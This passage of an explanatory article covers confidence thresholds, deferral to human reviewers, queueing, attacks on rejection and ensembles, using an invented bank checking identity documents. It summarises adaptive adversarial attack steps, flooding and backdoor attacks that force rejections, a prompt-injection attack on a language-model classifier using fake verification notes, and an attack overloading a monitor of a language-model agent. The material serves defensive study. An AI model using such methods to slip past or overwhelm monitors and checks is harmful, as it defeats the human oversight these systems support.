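A plain confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the reviewers are. If the model has an 80% chance of being right about a document and the reviewers are right on 70% of documents like it, sending it to them makes an error more likely. Learning-to-defer methods use past cases to estimate whether the model or the reviewers are more likely to be right about each new one.

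*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research that learns when to defer to a clinician. It uses the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to find the scores at which the model has been more accurate than clinicians. A few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC keeps the model's answer at those scores and defers to a clinician at the others, which are usually in the middle of the range. On British mammograms it cut false positives by 25% without missing any additional cancers, and in simulations clinicians had to read only a third of the cases. All the data were historical, so no clinician worked with the system.

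Other tests on medical records and images gave similar results. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports accuracy on chest X-rays showing signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model went first and deferred to a physician if unsure, 84.7% for the model alone, 82.4% when the physician went first and deferred to the model, and 80.8% for physicians alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

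The choice of method also affects how much work is left for people. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to an earlier method. The new version diagnosed fluid around the lung as well as the old one while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%.

### What a growing queue does

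Waiting times rise slowly at first and then very fast. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and take a randomly varying time. The average wait is

u ÷ (1 − u) × average handling time,

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases fill. With three-minute cases, the wait is 12 minutes when u is 80% and 57 minutes when u is 95%. At 100% the queue keeps growing. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they climb in the same way as the team approaches its limit.

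The bank's 13 reviewers can handle 1,560 documents a day, which leaves little to spare. If a new phone camera lowered coverage from 85% to 78%, 2,200 documents would arrive and the backlog would grow by 640 each day. After five days it would hold about two days of work. Such changes happen in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British hospitals tried Google's mammography model on live cases at 12 sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

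Reviewers could clear the 2,200 documents by spending two minutes on each instead of three. But if hurrying lowered their accuracy from 95% to 85%, they would make 330 errors a day on those documents instead of 110.

Long sessions may have a similar effect. Most learning-to-defer methods assume that a person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and falls as they tire, in one case from 90% to 100% and then down towards 70%. Their system counts the cases each reviewer has handled and can leave even a hard case to the model once the reviewer is tired. It was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, though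 this was likely, since the simulated reviewers tired in the way the system was built to handle.

Staff also need time for cases the model has accepted, because a bank that never rechecks any of them can't tell how many forgeries got through. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated these audits on three public datasets of financial transactions. The system approved or blocked 84%, 67% and 81% of transactions automatically, leaving 16%, 33% and 19% for analysts. Analysts also audited about 10%, 20% and 30% of the automatic decisions, which raised their workload to 24%, 46% and 43% of all transactions. The evidence needed to justify automation came in slowly when there were too few audits, while too many took more time than automation saved. If the invented bank audited 10% of its accepted documents, staff would need 42 hours a day on top of the 75.

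Hiring more reviewers isn't always possible. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study that found the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, and notes that the number of new radiologists has not kept pace with the number of images.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer

The formula treats the reviewers' accuracy as separate from the model's, but a reviewer who sees the model's label may follow it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it.

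*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a model. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

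The experiment's 30% error rate would be unusually high for a model across all cases, but it is ordinary among rejected cases. The bank's model mislabels 415 of the 1,500 documents it rejects, or 28%. If the staff saw those labels and their accuracy on the 415 dropped to 45.5%, as it did for the very experienced radiologists, they would make about 226 errors on these documents instead of 21.

The effect was smaller in other experiments. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the model's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Residents early in their training accounted for most of the decline. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathologists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with a model's advice.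 In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a wrong judgement 29 times. Time pressure didn't change how often they followed wrong advice, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked a model's suggestions, those sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that participants in the same experiment corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A review screen that lets staff accept the model's label with one click but makes them fill in a form to change it would therefore encourage them to accept it.

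Both breast-screening studies held back some of the model's output until the radiologist had looked at the image, and the radiologists often disagreed with it. In Germany they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, and 204 of the accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. In Sweden the highest-risk group made up about 1% of all examinations. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Showing the output second does not fully solve the problem, since the pathologists had also made their own estimate first.

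The Swedish researchers deliberately let radiologists see the risk scores. They expected people to look harder at high-risk images and to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. That reasoning works when the model's score is informative. The model is unsure about a rejected passport, so the label it gives is of little use to the reviewer and may mislead them. The bank would probably do better to hide the label.

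### When no reviewer is available in time

Screening programmes can wait for a radiologist to read an image, but an instant payment or an emergency scan may need a decision at once. When a decision is urgent, rejecting a case is useful only if the operator has a better fallback than the model's label.

When staff are available, the invented bank has two thresholds and reviews the documents between them, at $5 each. Without staff, it has a single threshold, which depends on the costs of a wrong refusal ($50) and an accepted forgery ($1,000). Accepting a document whose probability of forgery is q costs $1,000 × q on average, and refusing it costs $50 × (1 − q). These are equal at q = 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 4.8%, so the bank should accept documents below that threshold and refuse those above it. A passport with a 3% probability of forgery would go to staff if they were available. Without them,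 the bank should accept it, at an expected cost of $30, because refusing it would cost $48.50 on average.

Refusing every document that staff can't review may be the most expensive choice. At most 100 of the 1,500 rejected documents are forged, so the bank would turn away at least 1,400 honest applicants at a cost of $70,000 a day. Acting on the model's labels would cost at most $25,500, even if all five forgeries that the model misses were among the rejected documents. Refusing would cost less than acting on the labels if many more of the rejected documents were forged, or if an accepted forgery cost far more.

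Often there are too few reviewers. They should then start with the documents on which a review saves the most money, which are not the ones with the most uncertain predictions. Reviewing a document with a 50% probability of forgery saves about $20, because the bank would otherwise refuse it at an expected cost of $25. Reviewing one with a 4.8% probability saves about $43. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, automate this kind of choice for fraud detection. They estimate how likely each analyst is to be wrong about a case, then assign cases to minimise the total cost of errors within every analyst's daily limit. They tested the method on teams of nine simulated analysts.

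A bank can also make a decision that is easy to reverse. It could ask for a new photograph, which takes little effort and helps if glare was the problem, or open the account but block withdrawals until someone has checked the document. The block matters because forgers may learn how the bank treats unreviewed documents. If the bank accepted them automatically after an hour, forgers could get a fake through by flooding the queue.

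## What a confidence threshold costs an attacker

Staff can catch a forgery only if the model rejects it. A forger who knows this will aim for a document that the model accepts with a high score, which is often not much harder than finding one it mislabels.

### Why wrong answers can carry high confidence

Ordinary training pushes a neural network's score for the right category towards 1 on every training image, but doesn't teach the network to lower its score on inputs unlike those images. Pang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) that such networks tend to give scores of about 0.95 to ordinary images and adversarial examples alike. Their network labelled 95.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.22% after an attack slightly altered the images. They then set a threshold that rejected at most 5% of the images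 the network got right. Accuracy among the attacked images it accepted was 0.18%, so the threshold didn't help.

Classifiers built on language models have a similar weakness. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) describes attacks that added lines to texts to dictate the classifier's answer. One was a false note that editors had verified the article's category, and another was a ready-made answer with its confidence filled in as 1.0. The confidence scores often differed between altered and ordinary texts, but not reliably enough to block the attacks.

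### Adding the threshold to the attacker's goal

The usual attack looks for the small change that most lowers the score of the true label. With ten categories, this may leave several wrong labels sharing the probability, and a threshold would reject the result. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that gives the highest value of

f_k(x + δ), for any label k other than the true one,

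where f_k is the model's score for label k. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, ran this search as follows.

1. Start from the original image or from a small random change to it.
2. Work out how to adjust each pixel to raise the score of a wrong label, and take a small step that way.
3. If the total change exceeds ε, trim it back.
4. Keep the step only if the score rose. Otherwise, take smaller steps.
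5. After a fixed number of steps, start again from another random change, and keep the best result of all the runs.

With only two labels, lowering one score raises the other, so the usual attack already works against the threshold. The forger at the invented bank only has to keep going past the point where the label changes. Suppose the bank accepts a document without review when its score for "genuine" is at least 99.5%, the level its costs implied. The score depends on the difference between the model's two raw numbers. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and 5.3 gives 99.5%. A forgery that starts at −2, or 12%, needs an increase of 2 to change its label and 7.3 to pass the threshold. If the difference grows in proportion to how much the forger alters the document, passing the threshold takes between three and four times as much alteration as changing the label.

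Nobody at the bank looks at accepted documents unless the bank audits them, so a more visible alteration may not hurt the forger much. Against an undefended network, even the larger change needed to pass the threshold can be tiny. Stutz and colleagues attacked normally trained networks on three image collections, using thresholds that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified images. Of the images they could get past the threshold, the networks mislabelled 99.9% to 100%. Stricter thresholds, which rejected up to 5%, helped only slightly.

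Other ways of spotting altered inputs have done little better. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes how to get past ten detection methods, many of which failed even against attackers who didn't know about the detector.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses an attacker who can change only what a classifier observes. In a simple case with one measured feature, an operator who plans for the attacker's response and chooses the best rule for abstaining does at least as well as one who can't abstain, whatever abstention costs. This result doesn't cover the bank, because Chow's rule doesn't account for how forgers will respond to the threshold.

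### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, rejecting altered inputs instead of labelling them correctly lets a system withstand changes at most twice as large. This limit holds even though rejection seems easier, since the system only has to notice that something is wrong.

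The proof compares a detector, meaning a classifier that can also reject, with a classifier that must always give a label. A detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A classifier is robust on x at a given distance if it labels every altered version within that distance correctly. Tramèr's construction turns any detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

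1. Run the detector on the input received, x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use its label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose x̂ is an altered version of x, at most ε/2 away from it. The search can't fail, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but then

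distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector gives no wrong labels within ε of x, so the label of x′ is also correct. The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. This detector also rejects some unaltered inputs.

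The search in step 2 covers far too many inputs to run in practice. Tramèr uses it to check whether the results reported for a detector are plausible. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits how robust classifiers are. If so, a detector whose reported results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one is probably weaker than its designers think. This inference is based on experience and isn't part of the proof, and Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computing power would help.

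He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. For another detector, the permitted changes to images of handwritten digits were larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit.

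The result still allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can at the same accuracy, and to run quickly. Defences with a mathematical proof of robustness show almost exactly this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier had 39% accuracy when each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by up to 4, while a detector had 37% when each could change by up to 8.

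The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the inequality above, and the usual measure for patches, such as a sticker on a document, does not obey it. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary errors or attackers who ignore the threshold. Apruzzese's adversarial examples, for instance, came from inputs that a phishing detector had classed as uncertain, so rejection had worked on them.

### Training a model to be unsure

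In adversarial training, the standard defence, developers alter training images to make them as hard as possible to classify, then train the network to label them correctly. The network learns to be confident throughout the range of changes used in training, but attackers can often cause errors with slightly larger changes. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With a confidence threshold, its error rate under attack was 1.7% for changes of up to 0.3 and 100% for changes of up to 0.4.

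Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to lose confidence as the change grows. Half of each training batch consists of altered images. For these, the network learns to match

λ × (certainty in the right label) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every label),

with λ = (1 − size of change ÷ ε)¹⁰.

For an unaltered image, λ is 1 and the target confidence for the right label is 100%. With ten labels, a change a tenth the size of the limit gives a λ of 0.35 and a target of 41%. At the full limit the target is 10%, the same as for every other label. The network's confidence tends to stay low beyond the limit too, so a threshold can reject images with larger changes than those used in training.

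The table gives the error rate among altered images that could pass a threshold set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified images. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Normal training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (used in training) | 100.0% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.9% |
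| SVHN, 0.03 (used in training) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 100.0% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |

Confidence-calibrated training did much better against unfamiliar changes to the digits and house numbers, but on CIFAR-10 it had no clear advantage against these attacks. It also made the attacker search for longer. On the house numbers, the best single attack run achieved a 52.1% error rate against adversarial training, close to the 56.0% from all 84 runs together. Against confidence-calibrated training, the best run achieved 23.6% and all the runs together 39.1%. The attacks also needed up to 1,000 steps instead of 200. The longer search takes only extra computation if the attacker has a copy of the model, but each step takes far more effort for an attacker who has to query the real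 system.

Pang and colleagues changed the score instead. The ideal score would be the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which they call true confidence. When the network gives its top label more than 50%, true confidence is above 50% if that label is right and below 50% if it is wrong. A system that knew this number could reject every remaining mistake. In use, nobody knows the correct label, so they trained a small extra network to estimate a correction between 0 and 1:

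rectified confidence = confidence × correction.

Rectified confidence provably still separates right from wrong labels when the correction is slightly off, provided the top score exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − ξ), where ξ measures the error in the correction. That minimum score is 50% for a perfect correction and 67% when ξ is 0.5. For an adversarially trained network under attack, a threshold on ordinary confidence raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%, while a threshold on true confidence would have raised it to 88.8%. But the proof applies only where the correction is accurate enough, and an attacker can also try to make it inaccurate.

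### Counting the cost of rejecting altered inputs

The usual tests of these methods count every rejection of an altered input as a success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this ignores the harm a rejection can do. If a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign because of a barely visible mark, a person may have to take over, although the car could have read the sign correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise rejections, and do so more heavily when the change is small. Under one of their rules, rejecting an input with a change smaller than a set size counts as a full error, while rejecting one with a larger change carries no penalty.

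Confidence-calibrated training did well on MNIST by the usual measure. The model rejected 1.82% of ordinary digits and withstood changes of up to 0.4 on 75.5% of test images. But Chen and colleagues found that for 99.30% of test images, a change as small as 0.02 could make the model reject the image, and few people would notice a brightness shift of that size.

The training formula helps explain this. With a limit of 0.3, a change of 0.02 gives λ = 0.5, so the network learns to give the right label only about 55% confidence. A threshold that accepts only confident predictions will reject such a prediction.

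Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection, starts from an adversarially trained network. For each input, it searches a small surrounding area for the change most likely to alter the label, and rejects the input if the label changes. This is a fast approximation of Tramèr's reverse construction and takes 10 to 20 extra steps of computation per input.

The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images on which attackers caused an error by changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The first column counts an error when the model gives a wrong label or rejects an unaltered image. The second also counts rejections of images altered by up to a twentieth of that limit.

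| Method | Small rejections free | Small rejections count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Rectified rejection | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Consistent prediction-based rejection | 43.3% | 43.3% |

Confidence-calibrated training did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, partly because they used stronger attacks. Rectified rejection did no better than a plain threshold on an adversarially trained model. Chen and colleagues' own method did best, but attackers still succeeded on more than 40% of images.

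### Does better resistance bring better rejection?

A model that resists more attacks makes fewer mistakes, but a threshold helps only if the model gives the remaining mistakes low scores. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether resistance to attack and the scoring of mistakes improve together. They compared six established forms of adversarial training with one of their own. Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, training budgets and ways of varying the training images, so Sournac and colleagues kept these the same within each comparison and changed only the training objective. They trained each model three times and tested it on ordinary images, on noisy or blurred ones, and on images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

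Their main score averages, over all possible thresholds, the share of images that the model accepts and gets wrong, so lower is better. One recent method had a higher average accuracy on ordinary and attacked images than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but a slightly worse score (8.00 against 7.85). A more accurate model has fewer mistakes to accept, so its score should have been better.

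The results on attacked images alone show the reason. With one way of varying the training images, the newer method was right on 55.4% of attacked images and plain adversarial training on 52.2%, but they scored almost the same, at 12.27 and 12.35. A model that was less confident in all its mistakes than in any of its right answers would score half the square of its error rate, which is 9.95 for the newer method and 11.44 for the older one. The newer method was 2.3 points above its ideal score, and the older one 0.9. Adversarial training trains a model to label altered images correctly, but it doesn't directly require low confidence when the model gets them wrong.

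If an operator wants at most 5% of accepted predictions to be wrong during an attack, three strong methods can accept predictions for only 26%, 23% and 18% of the images. Each method classified about half or more of the attacked images correctly, so each could have covered over half if its confidence scores had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one. AutoAttack searches for any wrong label, whether or not the model is confident in it, so an attacker who also targeted the threshold would probably reduce coverage further.

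Sournac and colleagues' method trains the network to keep both its label and its confidence stable when an image changes. Its average score was 6.52, compared with 7.68 for the best established method, and it was also slightly more accurate. Their tests used small images, and other researchers have yet to design attacks specifically against it.

### Forcing good inputs below the threshold

Some attackers want the model to reject cases. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, distinguish over-confidence attacks, which make a model too sure, from under-confidence attacks, which make it too unsure. An attacker doesn't need to know the right answers to make a model unsure. Someone who altered patients' data in this way could overload a hospital with unnecessary tests. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*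 (2023) points out that operators use uncertainty estimates to decide which cases deserve more of their time, so false estimates also misdirect their effort.

An attacker needs a smaller change to force a rejection than to force a wrong label. A genuine passport scores 99.75% if the model's raw numbers for "genuine" and "forged" differ by 6. Reducing that difference by about 0.7 takes the score below the bank's 99.5% threshold, whereas getting the model to call the passport forged takes a reduction of more than 6. Flooding the bank with rejections may need no technical skill, since anyone can send blurred photographs.

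An attacker can also cause rejections by tampering with a model's training data. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked systems that act on a prediction only after proving that no small change to the input would alter it. After the attack, the systems could prove this for far fewer predictions and sent most inputs to the fallback.

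Suppose someone sends the invented bank 1,500 extra borderline documents a day, and the model rejects them all.

| | Normal day | Day with the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Documents received | 10,000 | 11,500 |
| Decided by the model | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Sent to staff | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Coverage | 85% | 74% |
| Review time at three minutes each | 75 hours | 150 hours |
| Review cost at $5 each | $7,500 | $15,000 |

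The bank's 13 reviewers can handle 1,560 documents a day, so the backlog grows by 1,440. If they take documents at random, about 720 of the 1,440 will be from ordinary applicants, nearly all of them honest. Refusing these applicants would cost the bank around $35,000 a day. Lowering the threshold until the reviewers could keep up would let the model decide on documents it often gets wrong, which may be what the attacker wanted.

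*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for a language-model agent that schedules machine maintenance. The monitor rejects doubtful cases and passes them to human planners. An attacker who could alter the sensor readings forced it to reject 96.1% of queries. The agent took no wrong action, but the planners had to handle almost every query. The monitor's limit on its average rejection rate held only for ordinary data, so a rate far above that limit indicates an attack. Attackers who force rejections on this scale are therefore easy to notice.

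A smaller flood can go unnoticed. The number of documents the bank rejects each day would typically vary by chance by about 36 either side of 1,500. An extra 70 a day would exceed the reviewers' spare capacity of 60, but would be hard to distinguish from a busy day. The bank would have to compare averages over several weeks to notice the increase, and even then it couldn't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the cause was an attacker or a new phone camera.

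Two theoretical papers calculate the limits of any system when an attacker adds inputs to a stream of ordinary ones. They count wrong predictions on all inputs, but rejections only on ordinary ones. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that an attacker can force a system that doesn't know what ordinary inputs look like into a combined number of mistakes and false rejections that grows at least with the square root of the number of inputs, T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, calculated how the two trade off. Against an attacker who plans everything in advance, a system can keep mistakes to about T^α if it accepts about d × T^(1−α) false rejections, where d measures how complex the possible rules are and the operator picks α between 0 and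 1. For 10,000 inputs and d = 1, ignoring constant factors, this means 100 of each at α = ½, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 false rejections at α = ¼.

A system that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can do far better. Its mistakes grow only with the logarithm of T, and it makes at most two false rejections on average. This gives the bank a reason to keep a sample of honest documents that attackers can't influence. However, both papers treat rejecting an attacker's input as free, while each rejection costs the bank $5 and takes up a place in the queue.

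Adversarial training helps somewhat against both kinds of attack on confidence. Ledda and colleagues measured the uncertainty span, the range of uncertainty values an attacker can produce by slightly changing one input. Adversarially trained models were less confident overall, but their span was narrower, so an attacker could move the score less in either direction.

### Operators who abuse rejection

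An operator can also use a threshold dishonestly. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes the model unsure about them, sends them through a long review and waits for them to give up. Regulators see few refusals, and the model appears cautious.

The researchers demonstrated this by training a model normally, then training it further to be less confident about a chosen group while still predicting the right labels. With their settings for credit data, which has two outcomes, the model learns to give the correct outcome a probability of 60% for people in that group. Any threshold above 60% then rejects nearly all of them.

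In the test on credit data, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, and accuracy for the group stayed at about 94%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing. The change was visible in the model's calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it was 11 points around the confidence level chosen for the group.

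Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit based on this gap. The auditor supplies labelled cases, and the lender runs the model on them. The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it used the real model and calculated the gap correctly, without revealing how the model works. On the credit data this took 0.42 seconds per case. For a large image model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per case, so checking 10,000 passport photographs would take about 38 days on the laptop they used.

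A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since models can be poorly calibrated for innocent reasons. The invented bank's old driving licences could cause a similar gap without any intent to deceive. Passing the audit is weak evidence of honesty if the auditor's test cases include few people from the affected group. The manipulation became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of that group from the test cases.

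## How ensembles change accuracy and running cost

An ensemble can correct some of the mistakes that a confidence threshold would just pass to staff, provided its models make different mistakes. If every model mislabels the same passport, the extra models raise the running cost without correcting the error.

### Rules for combining several answers

The usual way to combine neural networks is to average their probabilities for each label, as Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* A majority vote ignores the probabilities and picks the label that most models give. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose three models estimate the chance that a forged passport is genuine at 60%, 55% and 5%. A majority vote accepts the passport because two of the three models label it genuine, but averaging labels it forged because the mean is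 40%.

The Brier score of the averaged prediction is never worse than the members' average Brier score, and the gap between them equals the variance of the members' probabilities. For the forged passport, the members' squared errors are 0.36, 0.30 and 0.0025, which average 0.22, while the ensemble's squared error is 0.16. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, and here the third model alone does far better.

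Other rules favour one label. The bank can refuse a document if any model labels it forged. A forgery then gets through only when every model misses it, but each added model adds its own false alarms. If the bank refuses a document only when all models label it forged, it gets few false alarms but misses many forgeries. A more cautious bank could accept or refuse a document only when all models agree, and send the rest to staff.

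Suppose the invented bank has three models that each err on 5% of forged and 5% of genuine documents, and that their errors are independent. A majority is wrong when two or three members are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%.

The table applies each rule to a day with 100 forged and 9,900 genuine documents.

| Rule | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents refused | Sent to staff |
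|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5 | 495 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 0.7 | 72 | 0 |
| Any model may raise the alarm | 0.01 | 1,412 | 0 |
| All must agree to refuse | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| All must agree on either label | 0.01 | 1 | 1,425 |

At the earlier prices of $1,000 for an accepted forgery, $50 for a wrongful refusal and $5 for a review, the majority vote costs about $4,300 a day and the single model costs $29,750. Letting any model raise the alarm costs over $70,000, so that rule suits tasks where false alarms are cheap. Requiring agreement on either label costs about $7,200, nearly all of it for reviews.

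Engineers have used the agreement rule in safety systems. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the Airbus A310's flap controls, which ran two separately written programs and disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs disagreed. Both responses were safe because the aircraft could fly and land on backup procedures and the trains could stop.

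### When models fail together

The 0.725% figure assumes that one model's mistake makes another's no more likely, which is false if glare spoils a photograph for all of them. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two models tend to fail on the same inputs. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ fail together at a rate of p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the rate at which they would fail together by coincidence if their errors were unrelated, and the second adds the failures they share. If each model errs on 5% of cases, the square root is 4.75%, so both fail on 0.25% of cases when ρ = 0 and on 2.6% when ρ = 0.5.

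Suppose the bank runs two such models and acts only when they agree. With only two possible labels, two wrong models always agree, so the bank acts on every document that both get wrong. Staff see the documents that exactly one model gets wrong.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,262 |
| Both wrong, so the system errs | 25 | 263 |
| Models disagree, so staff decide | 950 | 475 |
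| Coverage | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Selective risk | 0.28% | 2.8% |

Raising the correlation ρ between the two models' errors from 0 to 0.5 halves the review queue, but about ten times as many errors pass without review. A bank that tracked only the queue would prefer the correlated pair. If staff are right on 95% of the documents they review, the whole system makes about 72 errors a day when ρ = 0 and 286 when ρ = 0.5. The single model with a threshold makes 160 errors a day but needs 1,500 reviews.

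With three models, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often the majority is wrong. If all three err on 5% of documents and every pair has ρ = 0.5, the majority's error rate can be anywhere from 2.6% to 7.4%. It is lowest when every shared failure involves all three models. It is highest, and worse than any single model's, when the models mostly fail two at a time, because each wrong pair outvotes the model that is right.

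Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together. He also analyses a simple case in which every model is wrong on certain inputs and the models err independently on the rest. With the bank's figures, every model would be wrong on the same documents, about 2.6% of the total, and each would err on 2.5% of the others. A majority vote of three would then make 274 errors a day, compared with 72 if all their errors were independent. A vote of a hundred would still make about 256. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that as voters are added, the error rate approaches the share of cases that most such voters would get wrong, plus half of any on which they would split evenly.

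### Programs written separately

Software engineers tried majority voting on ordinary programs long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the most common output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss it. The 27 programs each passed 200 tests before the main experiment. On a million random inputs, 23 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would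 fail together on about 126 inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Shared faults appeared across both universities. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may still help, but less than it would if programs failed independently.

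In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. It helped most against bad programs, as the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times. Voting could not remove mistakes that the programs shared. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

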